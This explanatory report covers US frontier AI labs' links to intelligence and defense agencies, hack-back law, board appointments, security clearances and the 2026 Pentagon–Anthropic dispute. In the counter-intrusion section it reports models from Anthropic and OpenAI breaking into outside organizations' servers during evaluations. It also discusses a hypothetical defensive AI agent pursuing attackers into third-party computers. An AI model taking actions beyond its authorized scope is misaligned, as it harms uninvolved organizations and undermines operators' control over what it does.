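# Frontier AI labs' ties to US intelligence and defense agencies, as seen by rival states

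## What counts as counter-intrusion, and who may lawfully do it

The main US frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Thieves, some of them working for foreign governments, try to steal these models. Former intelligence chiefs sit on some of the labs' boards, several labs hold defense contracts, and press reports say the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, uses their models. Because of these ties, it is unclear whether China or Russia would see a lab that strikes back at an intruder as a company defending itself or as acting for the US government.

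A lab can respond to an intruder by banning an account or by breaking into a foreign server. These leave different traces, and US law treats the first as routine and the second as a crime. It also helps to distinguish what a rival government can observe, what its officials say in public, and what they privately believe.

### Four levels of counter-intrusion

Counter-intrusion means anything a lab does about an intruder or abuser beyond repairing its own defenses. Four levels run from the mildest to the most severe:

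1. Acts inside the lab's own systems, such as banning an account or cutting an intruder's connection.
2. Publicly naming the intruder.
3. Hidden detection code in software that runs on other people's machines.
4. Hack-back, in which the victim enters or disrupts computers it does not own.

A lab has the most freedom on its own network. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026), by lawyers at the US firm Crowell & Moring, describes a company that lures fraudsters to a fake website and records their internet addresses, locations and browser details. The paper rates this as low-risk. In its 2018 guidance for victims of cyber incidents, the Department of Justice accepts that a system administrator may let an intrusion continue in order to trace its source.

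Outsiders can see very little of this. A banned user learns that the account has stopped working. A hacker finds a dead connection, or notices nothing while the lab records the intrusion. Neither can tell whether the lab then passed its evidence to the US government. The Department of Justice "strongly recommend[s]" that victims hand over the apparent origin of an attack immediately, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share threat data protection from liability and exempts that data from disclosure laws. A foreign intelligence officer who can read this advice but cannot see whether labs follow it could reasonably assume that they do.

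In February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to a secondary account by the website Flalingo, Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fake accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. Unlike outsiders, the accused companies could check the charge against their own records, but they could not see what evidence Anthropic held back or whether officials in Washington had read the statement first. Labs do not always disclose this much. In May 2026 Google announced that it had disrupted a criminal group's attempt to use AI to exploit an unknown software flaw. *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the company disclosed little about the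 attackers.

Hidden detection code leaves evidence in the other side's hands. An engineer in Beijing can take the program apart, find the concealed function and watch what it collects and where it sends the data. Anthropic's detection measure in Claude Code, its programming tool, belongs at this level. So do "canary tokens", which a defender plants in a file to report the address and location of whoever opens it. Raghavan and colleagues consider a token lawful on the defender's own network, but think it could break anti-hacking law if it keeps reporting after a thief has copied the file elsewhere. The policy program Aspen Digital treats such tokens as an open question. Code in a product that the user chose to install is probably easier to defend legally than a token in a stolen file, although people could disagree about how much hidden collection a vendor's terms of service can cover. The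 person who finds the code cannot see these legal distinctions, and a concealed function that reports to an American server looks a good deal like a spy agency's implant. The best clue that its purpose is commercial may be that it collects only a narrow range of data.

The target of a hack-back can see its effects, such as missing files, a failed server or an unfamiliar login, but finds little evidence of who did it. Skilled attackers route their work through other people's machines, and a careful company would presumably do the same. The target would then have to infer who was responsible from motive and timing. If the reprisal came a few days after the theft, the target would suspect the lab, but it would equally suspect any US agency that the lab had called for help.

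As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a frontier lab hacking back against an intruder. The closest events were accidents during testing, which no intruder had provoked. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into three outside organizations, according to PBS. The testers had given the models a fictional scenario and told them to retrieve a secret from another machine on the network. Two of the three organizations had not detected the activity. About a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup, during an evaluation. These cases still matter here because a foreign organization in the same position would have trouble telling an accident from an attack.

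### US law on hack-back

The main obstacle to a private hack-back is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the principal US anti-hacking statute, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization or to send code that intentionally causes damage. A victim's motive is no defense. Deleting data on someone else's computer counts as damage, as Aspen Digital points out, so a lab that wiped its own stolen files from a thief's server would probably commit an offense. The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in 2021, when it held that using an authorized account for an improper purpose is not by itself a violation, but that does not help a victim who has no authorized account on the attacker's machine. In 2015 the Justice Department advised victims not to access, damage or impair a system that appears to be involved in an attack, since "[r]egardless of motive, doing so is likely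 illegal" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Best Practices Guidance on Cyber Incidents*).

Hackers often work from hijacked corporate servers, university networks and home devices, and the owners can also sue a company that damages these systems by mistake while hacking back.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies monitor their systems for a cybersecurity purpose, share threat data with each other and with the government, and operate "defensive measures". Congress defined that term to exclude any measure that destroys, disables, gives unauthorized access to or substantially harms a system whose owner has not consented. Raghavan and colleagues therefore read the Act as ruling out any operation on an attacker's infrastructure. Scholars writing for the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, hold that it neither authorizes nor prohibits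 hack-back. The disagreement makes little practical difference to a lab, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act still applies even if the 2015 Act is neutral.

The 2015 Act lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, according to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026). A stopgap now keeps its protections in place, but only until December 11, 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026). A lapse would weaken the legal cover for monitoring and sharing, but it would not legalize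 hack-back, because the anti-hacking statute has no expiry date.

AI makes it harder to keep defensive action inside the defender's own network. Raghavan and colleagues imagine a defensive AI agent that treats a compromised machine as one more system to probe, follows the attacker out of the company's network and acts against a third party's computers. The company would remain liable even though no employee had decided to act outside its network. Raghavan and colleagues also discuss Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A company could use Mythos to find a weakness in ransomware and clean its own machines, but it would break the law by using the same weakness against the criminals' control servers.

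A company can still act beyond its own network if it gets a court's authorization. Microsoft worked with the FBI from 2013 to disrupt a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that had stolen more than $500 million from financial institutions. In 2020 it obtained an emergency court order that let it disable the control servers of Trickbot, another criminal network. In 2026 Google used court-authorized takedowns to remove dozens of domains belonging to IPIDEA, a large residential proxy network that disguises traffic by routing it through home internet connections. These actions have a sound legal basis and the operators can see exactly what happened to them, but they also see a US court acting at the company's request, sometimes alongside the FBI.

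Stener's *Delegating Hacking Back* reports that advocates of looser rules have proposed licensing private operations since about 2013, sometimes under the old name "letters of marque". It also reports that Congress has twice declined to pass the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have let victims hack back, because of concerns about attribution, foreign policy and immunity. The paper proposes another route, in which cleared contractors would work under section 1030(f) of the anti-hacking statute, which exempts the lawfully authorized activity of US law-enforcement and intelligence agencies.

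President Trump has since taken a similar approach. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum of August 12, orders a program under which vetted US companies may hack foreign criminal groups. The Justice and Homeland Security departments run the program jointly, must approve each operation in writing, and may require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million. Companies act "exclusively" on behalf of the federal government and under its supervision, so any hack they carry out with permission is a US government operation. US law thus has no category of lawful, purely private hack-back, and a lab that broke into a foreign server on its own initiative would be committing a crime at home.

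Frontier labs could come into contact with the program without joining it. Participating companies may use threat information from other firms to propose operations, so a lab's record of an intrusion could become the basis for an operation. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) includes economic espionage among the common crimes it lists in its account of the program. For now the prospect is fairly remote. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October officials were still choosing the program's leaders, and that payment and legal protection for companies remained unsettled. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of large companies will accept such ill-defined risks. Crowell, the firm where Raghavan and his co-authors work, has warned clients that adversaries may come to view participating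 firms as "combatants, not victims".

The memorandum is public, so Russia and other foreign governments can compare it with earlier US statements. In it, Trump commits the United States to using "all instruments of national power, including the innovative capabilities of the private sector". Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had earlier said that the administration was not asking companies to conduct offensive operations.

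### The NSA and Cyber Command

The NSA and Cyber Command do most of what a rival state would call American hacking. The NSA collects foreign intelligence from communications and computer networks, including by breaking into them, and helps protect sensitive US systems. Cyber Command, the military command for cyber operations, defends the Pentagon's networks and can disrupt an adversary's. Spying and military action fall under different legal authorities and different congressional oversight.

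*Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Army General Joshua Rudd nevertheless leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, which share resources and a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland. A break-in to gather intelligence and a break-in to prepare an attack look much the same to the computer's owner, who cannot rely on a separation between the two agencies for reassurance about the purpose. Shared leadership does not prove that Cyber Command receives what a company gives the NSA. But even if a company that helps the NSA find software flaws intends only defense, a Chinese analyst has no way to confirm that Cyber Command will not get the results.

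The NSA's reorganization has made the boundary between the agency and Cyber Command less clear. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the NSA is replacing its directorates with five centers, for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, and that people familiar with the plan could not say how it would change relations between the two. Cyber Command, meanwhile, raised its request for an "AI for Cyber Operations" effort from $5 million for fiscal 2026 to $138 million for fiscal 2027 (Matishak, 2026).

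Neither agency runs the new program for private companies, but its procedures must include "deconfliction" with the Department of War and the intelligence community, meaning checks that operations do not interfere with one another. The intelligence agencies could therefore learn of a company's operation against a criminal group before it began.

### Three senses of attribution

Attribution, or deciding who is behind a cyber operation, involves three different judgments. Technical attribution identifies the machines and people that carried out the operation, using logs, code and working habits. Legal attribution determines whether a state is responsible for their conduct under international law. Political attribution is a government's decision to hold someone responsible, publicly or privately. Investigators in Beijing might establish that an attack came from servers rented by a US lab and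 still have no legal grounds for calling it an American state operation. The Chinese government could accuse Washington anyway, or it could stay silent even if it were sure Washington was involved.

The US private-sector program raises the same problem. US officials must assume that a foreign criminal group is independent of its government unless "clear intelligence" shows that it is part of the state or wholly under state direction. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law observes that this rule is broad enough to cover criminal groups with state support. A company could therefore lawfully attack hackers whom Washington classes as criminals but Moscow or Beijing regards as useful, or even as its own.

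Hackers make these judgments too, and faster than diplomats do. When the FBI disrupted the operations of Flax Typhoon, a China-based hacking group, the hackers flooded the FBI and its partners with junk traffic. Raghavan and colleagues write that the hackers gave up only once they realized they were attacking the FBI. A private company would not have had that protection. This is a single episode, and the account comes from the American side; Raghavan is a former special counsel to the FBI director. But it suggests that a lab may not always be worse off if an intruder mistakes it for the US government.

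## Former officials on boards and security clearances for lab staff

The most prominent former intelligence chief at a frontier lab is Paul Nakasone, a retired four-star Army general who sits on OpenAI's board. He directed the NSA and commanded Cyber Command from 2018 until February 2024. He had a large part in creating Cyber Command and led it for longer than anyone else, so foreign intelligence services knew his name long before he became involved in AI.

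### Nakasone's appointment

On June 13, 2024, four months after Nakasone left office, OpenAI (2024) announced that he had joined its board and would sit on its Safety and Security Committee. The company gave mostly defensive reasons. It wanted help protecting its training supercomputers, its model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) and its customers' data, and it hoped to learn how AI could detect cyberattacks on hospitals, schools and banks. The announcement contained nothing about work for the government.

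OpenAI had set up the committee only two weeks before it appointed Nakasone, after several leaders of its previous safety team quit and the company disbanded the team. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024), OpenAI was also trying to convince skeptics that it was doing enough to make its models safe. The choice may have had the opposite effect abroad, since headlines focused on his old job, as in ABC News' *OpenAI appoints former top US cyberwarrior Paul Nakasone to its board*.

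Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013 and has lived in Russia since, attacked the appointment of Nakasone, a former NSA director, to OpenAI's board the next morning. "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," he wrote on X (Roytburg 2024). He called the appointment a "calculated betrayal" of everyone's rights and wrote that a company could have only one reason for making it, but did not state the reason. He offered no evidence that Nakasone would pass users' data to the NSA. Snowden is not a Russian official, so his post does not show what the Russian government thinks.

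OpenAI's *Our structure* still listed Nakasone as a director in June 2026, at least two years after he took the seat. The job is part-time. After leaving the Army, he also became the founding director of an institute of national defense and a research professor of engineering, according to Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024).

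### What a director can and cannot direct

Nakasone cannot give orders to OpenAI's staff, because directors act by vote and leave daily management to the executives. But his committee has the unusual power to delay releases. It began as an advisory group that included the chief executive, Sam Altman. In September 2024, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company made it an independent oversight body led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, with Nakasone and two other directors as members. Executives brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and it can delay a release until they address its concerns. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business, and it oversees security in both.

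The committee has used this power sparingly. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, found no public evidence that the committee has any staff. It also points out that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. Given that lapse, a part-time director is badly placed to run a secret operation from the boardroom.

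The former NSA director on OpenAI's board is well placed to get information about the company. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI's for-profit company, lets directors inspect corporate records for purposes related to their role. If he wanted to know about an intrusion, he would probably only have to ask.

The committee might also have a say in how OpenAI responds to an intruder. It is responsible for "safety and security" decisions, but as Not For Private Gain notes, OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words, and nobody outside the company knows whether the committee reviewed its contract with the Pentagon. Breaking into a thief's server would be a security decision on any ordinary reading, so the former head of Cyber Command might well vote on it. A rival state could look up who sits on the committee, though it could not see the vote.

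Nakasone also keeps some obligations to the government. Like everyone who has held a US security clearance, he is bound for life not to disclose classified information. Federal law barred him, as a retired four-star general, from lobbying the Defense Department for two years, until early 2026. Retired career officers who draw military pay remain subject to military law, and the government can recall them to active duty. An analyst in Beijing could accurately cite that last rule to argue that Nakasone never really left the Army, though most Americans would regard it as a formality.

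He also owes duties to OpenAI, including confidentiality. He may not give the company's secrets to the NSA on his own initiative, or the NSA's secrets to the company. Outsiders cannot check whether he follows either rule.

### Other hires, advisers and reservists

Before Nakasone, OpenAI's board included Will Hurd, a former congressman and former CIA officer. OpenAI praised his understanding of both AI and public policy when he joined in 2021, and he left in 2023 to run for president. When OpenAI formed its safety committee in May 2024, it said it would consult Rob Joyce, who was already advising it on security, and John Carlin (OpenAI, 2024). Joyce had been the NSA's cybersecurity director and Carlin a Justice Department official, according to Carrier Management (2024).

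In November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former Secretary of the Army, as "Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization" to work with allied governments and help its teams understand what national security institutions need. He had left the Pentagon only two months earlier, and Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, thinks the move could raise conflict-of-interest concerns (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*). Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was hiring from the CIA to counter foreign spies, according to Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

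Some technology executives have gone the other way and joined the military part-time. The Army swore in four of them as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve on June 13, 2025, and announced it in a press release, the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025). They were Kevin Weil, who was still OpenAI's chief product officer, Bob McGrew, its former chief research officer, and executives from Meta and from Palantir, a data company with large defense contracts. The four serve as advisers, and their work has had little to do with hacking. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) lists munitions supply chains, investment in the Army's own factories, and strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology. None of the three executives in the second group works for a frontier lab, and the Army now describes Weil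 as OpenAI's former product chief.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to its board and to the same committee as Nakasone. Christiano, a civilian, is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, including for capabilities that matter to national security. Of the labs' ties to government, this one looks closest to a government seat on a board. He keeps the government job but will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026), published by the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), wrongly calls him the head of the center and does not mention the recusal. It raises the conflict of interest and predicts more "revolving door" appointments of this kind, but does not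 suggest espionage.

Anthropic has fewer former officials in positions of formal power but more as advisers. Anthropic (2025) announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August 2025, with eleven members, among them former senators and former defense and intelligence leaders. Its stated purpose is to help the United States and closely allied democracies keep their technological lead, with applications that include intelligence analysis. The members include David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, who was the NSA's director of cybersecurity and before that Cyber Command's executive director, according to ExecutiveBiz. The council is only advisory, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust has formal power because it selects members of Anthropic's board. Anthropic has appointed Richard Fontaine to the Trust. He worked at the National Security Council and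 the State Department and served on the Defense Policy Board. Joel Meyer, a former Homeland Security official, runs Anthropic's business with civilian federal agencies, according to CSET's *Joel Meyer*.

### How security clearances work

A security clearance is government permission for a person or a company's site to handle classified information. Former officials do not own their clearances and cannot simply take them to a new job, and joining a board does not grant one.

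The clearance process starts with the company, which needs a sponsor to get a facility clearance. The sponsor is usually an agency that wants to give it classified work or a contractor that already holds a clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, then checks whether foreigners own or influence the company, and the company's key managers must get personal clearances. Directors without one can normally stay on the board if the company formally excludes them from classified matters, so a lab could do secret work that most of its directors knew little about.

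An employee also needs a sponsor, normally the cleared employer, and must need the clearance for the job. The applicant, who with rare exceptions must be a US citizen, fills in a long questionnaire about foreign contacts, travel, debts and drug use. Investigators check the answers, and officials decide whether the person is eligible for access at the Confidential, Secret or Top Secret level. To see classified information, an eligible person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need that particular information for their work. The most sensitive intelligence requires separate approval and sometimes a polygraph test. When the work ends, security staff debrief the employee, who must still keep the information secret.

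A job advertisement for OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* lists almost the same steps. The specialist, based in San Francisco or Washington, verifies clearances, requests access, arranges briefings and debriefings, and keeps records in government databases. Applicants must already hold Top Secret eligibility and current access to compartmented intelligence. The advertisement describes the caseload as "high-volume", and the specialist is expected to find ways to reduce the backlog, which suggests that OpenAI has more than a handful of cleared employees. When xAI launched its government products in July 2025, it offered government customers the help of cleared engineers. Press reports that lab engineers work inside the NSA also imply that those engineers have clearances, since the agency could hardly admit them otherwise.

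The duty of secrecy also applies inside the company. A cleared engineer may not describe a classified project to an uncleared manager, however senior. A lab's spokesman could therefore honestly deny knowing about an operation in which one of the lab's employees took part. A foreign government that knows how clearances work has reason to discount such a denial.

Extending clearances to more lab staff, as some propose, would widen this problem. In August 2025 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 40 percent chance that before 2028 the US government would require clearances for the people who lead development of the top models at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic (*Will the US government mandate security clearance*, 2025). Their estimates varied widely and predate the rapid advances of 2026. Clearances also normally require US citizenship, and about 70 percent of leading AI researchers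 in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to figures cited in an article in Just Security, a US law and policy journal. Some have since become citizens, but a clearance rule would probably still push many out of the work they lead. The article recommends vetting employees according to the risk of their particular jobs, as part of the plans that companies already write to keep controlled technology from foreign governments. That would protect secrets without giving researchers government clearances, and rivals would have less reason to regard them as part of the state.

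### Chinese recruitment of clearance holders

On June 3, 2026, the FBI, Britain's MI5 and the domestic intelligence agencies of Australia, Canada and New Zealand warned that Chinese military intelligence was using false job advertisements to recruit people with access to secrets. The agencies, whose countries share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance, called the joint notice unprecedented, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, ‘Five Eyes’ Allies Warn of LinkedIn China Spying Threat* (2026).

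The agencies described the method in *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, a bulletin from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Intelligence officers or their associates pose as recruiters for consultancies or think tanks and advertise for defense or foreign policy analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork. They rank the résumés by likely access to sensitive information and interview the best candidates online, sometimes probing for government contacts. Candidates write a trial report on a harmless subject, such as China's relations with another country. The supposed client then wants "privileged" information, and the conversation moves to an encrypted messaging service. Recruits earn from a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report.

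The Associated Press' *Five Eyes alliance warns that China is targeting personnel* (2026) quotes Dan Jarvis, Britain's security minister, urging potential targets to watch for signs of approaches from China. The warning covers clearance holders, military personnel and people with indirect access, such as academics and journalists. It does not mention AI labs, but a lab employee with a Top Secret clearance fits the description just as an arms manufacturer's employee would, and also knows things about frontier models that Chinese developers would like to learn.

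Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded on June 4 by accusing the Five Eyes of having long conducted "massive systemic espionage" and calling it ironic for such an organization to accuse China (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 4, 2026*, 2026). She did not address whether the job advertisements were real, and she repeated her answer when a reporter asked again the next day, according to the ministry's transcript of that briefing. Chinese state television repeated the argument to foreign audiences in CGTN's *China points to irony behind Five Eyes' spy allegations* (2026).

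Her reply reveals little about what Chinese officials believe. If the Western agencies are right, China's conduct is more informative, because it shows that Chinese military intelligence sees a clearance as a useful sign that someone has access to secrets. An officer who searches LinkedIn for clearance holders will eventually find some who list an AI lab as their employer.

### Security expertise or a channel into the firm

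The innocent explanation for most of these ties is that labs need people who know how foreign spies work. The head of Strider, a company that tracks state-backed espionage, told reporters that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries, according to Constantin. Most people who have spent years defending networks against foreign governments did so while working for a government. Joyce and Luber both ran the NSA's cybersecurity work, the defensive side of the agency, and a lab worried about the theft of its weights would look for that experience.

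This explanation fits Driscoll and Anthropic's council less well, since their stated purpose is to bring the companies closer to national security institutions. To that extent, a channel between the labs and the government clearly exists, and the disagreement is over what it is used for. A former official might only explain to a company what the Pentagon wants to buy, or might pass along agency requests that the company finds hard to refuse.

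Snowden's suspicion about users' data is the weaker form of the charge, because the NSA does not need a friendly board member to get data. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Nakasone publicly defended while in office, lets the government compel US communications providers to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. A former NSA director's personal standing would matter more for help that the law does not readily compel, such as early access to a model, a private tip about a software flaw or a decision to act against a particular intruder. There is no public evidence that Nakasone or any other former official has arranged such help, but this is only weak evidence that none has, since secrecy rules would conceal most signs of it.

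A board seat seems a poor guide to which agencies use a lab's models. OpenAI had a former NSA director on its board in March 2026, when it revised its contract with the Pentagon. Altman announced then that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under that contract, The Information reported. A suspicious foreign official could still dismiss this assurance as a promise between two American parties that no outsider can inspect.

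Washington has since made the suspicious interpretation more plausible. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the US intelligence agencies, also took charge of AI policy at the White House, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A lab that wants to discuss regulation or export rules with the White House may now be talking to the country's top intelligence official. Because the same people would be involved, an ordinary lobbying meeting would be hard to distinguish from an intelligence contact from abroad.

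*美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing for good relations with Washington by hiring former Trump administration officials. It reports at least two such appointments at Anthropic in 2026, one of them to the board. In this account the companies are seeking influence over the government, which is nearly the reverse of Snowden's charge. The report concerns hires other than Nakasone and is not a statement of the Chinese government's view.

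## Defense contracts and the dispute over who controls the models

A contract ties a lab to the government more firmly than a former official on its board does, because it obliges the company to deliver something. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Eight months later the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its model for all lawful purposes. Much of the dispute took place in court filings and on social media, where foreign governments could easily follow it.

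### What the July 2025 contracts required

The $200 million was a ceiling, and the four companies were to compete for individual task orders, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). Official announcements gave few other details. The Intercept, an American news site, later sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The uses included logistics, intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

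The contracts also set up an exchange of information. The Pentagon could brief the labs on its missions and the threats it faces, and the labs would comment on its AI strategy, forecast the risks of coming models and join crisis simulations. Google agreed to brief the Pentagon on how US adversaries use AI, in classified and unclassified sessions. A February 27, 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations. Cyber Command is one of these, but The Intercept does not report that OpenAI has sent anyone there.

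Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Much of the work in the papers is ordinary consulting, and The Intercept mentions no clause under which a lab would itself hack anyone. But the government redacted the descriptions of several later deliverables, so suspicious readers in Beijing can only guess what they cover.

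### The Pentagon's request for fewer refusals

A lab can limit what customers do with a model by training it to decline certain requests, or by forbidding certain uses in the contract and trusting the customer to comply. The Pentagon objected to both kinds of limit, and its objection to trained refusals became known through the same lawsuit.

One version of OpenAI's contract called for "Mission Models", defined as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI agreed to this. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days afterward said that the document was not the final version.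 OpenAI says that it rejected the wording in a draft, and the Pentagon says that the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. The version signed on February 27 also has a section headed "Mission Models", but the government redacted all the text beneath the heading.

The papers therefore show what the Pentagon wanted, but not whether it got it. If OpenAI's account is right, the company was independent enough to remove a clause the Pentagon had asked for. Outsiders cannot check this because neither party has released the final text.

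Government customers get models that differ from the public ones. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. National security users have a separate version, Claude Gov. A Chinese engineer who tests the public ChatGPT or Claude may therefore learn little about how readily the version on an American military network would help with an attack.

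### Which models reached classified networks

US defense and intelligence agencies adopted Claude well before other labs' models. They have used it since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits between Anthropic and the government. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

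Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Claude was still the only model available in the military's classified systems, through Palantir. The other three labs' models ran on unclassified systems. That changed within weeks of the break with Anthropic. On May 1 the Pentagon announced deals for classified use with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, xAI and the startup Reflection, according to TechYes (2026). The blog Live in the Future adds Oracle as an eighth company and says the agreements cover the two highest security tiers, secret and top secret.

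| Company | July 2025 award | Where its model ran in February 2026 | Position since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $200 million | Classified systems, through Palantir | Excluded; the Pentagon is replacing Claude |
| OpenAI | Up to $200 million | Unclassified systems | Cleared for classified use; first deal February 27 |
| Google | Up to $200 million | Unclassified systems | Cleared for classified use |
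| xAI | Up to $200 million | Unclassified systems | Cleared for classified use |

The Pentagon moved quickly to replace Anthropic, its only supplier of AI models for classified work. By September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). One official boasted that the department had put a new Google model into service within four days of its commercial release. A rival state would have little reason to take comfort from one lab's refusal, since several others are ready to take over the work.

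### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had accepted a great deal of military work before the dispute began. By January 2026 its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Pentagon officials later complained that the company had presented 25 pages of demands. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

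Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes it possible to monitor Americans in ways existing law did not anticipate. He supported the limit on weapons because he did not think Claude was reliable enough to kill people without supervision. Hegseth replied that Raytheon does not tell the military how to use the missiles it makes.

The dispute also involved a real operation, the January 3 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. After the raid, an Anthropic executive raised questions with Palantir about Claude's role. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the negotiations, took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software during a mission. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and the court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to this use of Claude.

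To rival states, the uses Anthropic accepted may matter more than the ones it refused. Its ban on surveillance protected only Americans, and neither of its limits restricted hacking. A Chinese official could conclude from the court record that the most defiant American lab had no contractual objection to its model being used against Chinese networks.

### The ultimatum and OpenAI's deal

At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a procurement measure that shuts a supplier out of defense work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later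 pointed out in her ruling that the two threats contradict each other, because the company could hardly be both indispensable and a danger.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran within hours. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude in the campaign, including to identify targets.

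Anthropic received formal notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had signed a memorandum describing Anthropic as a hostile party and an "unacceptable national security threat".

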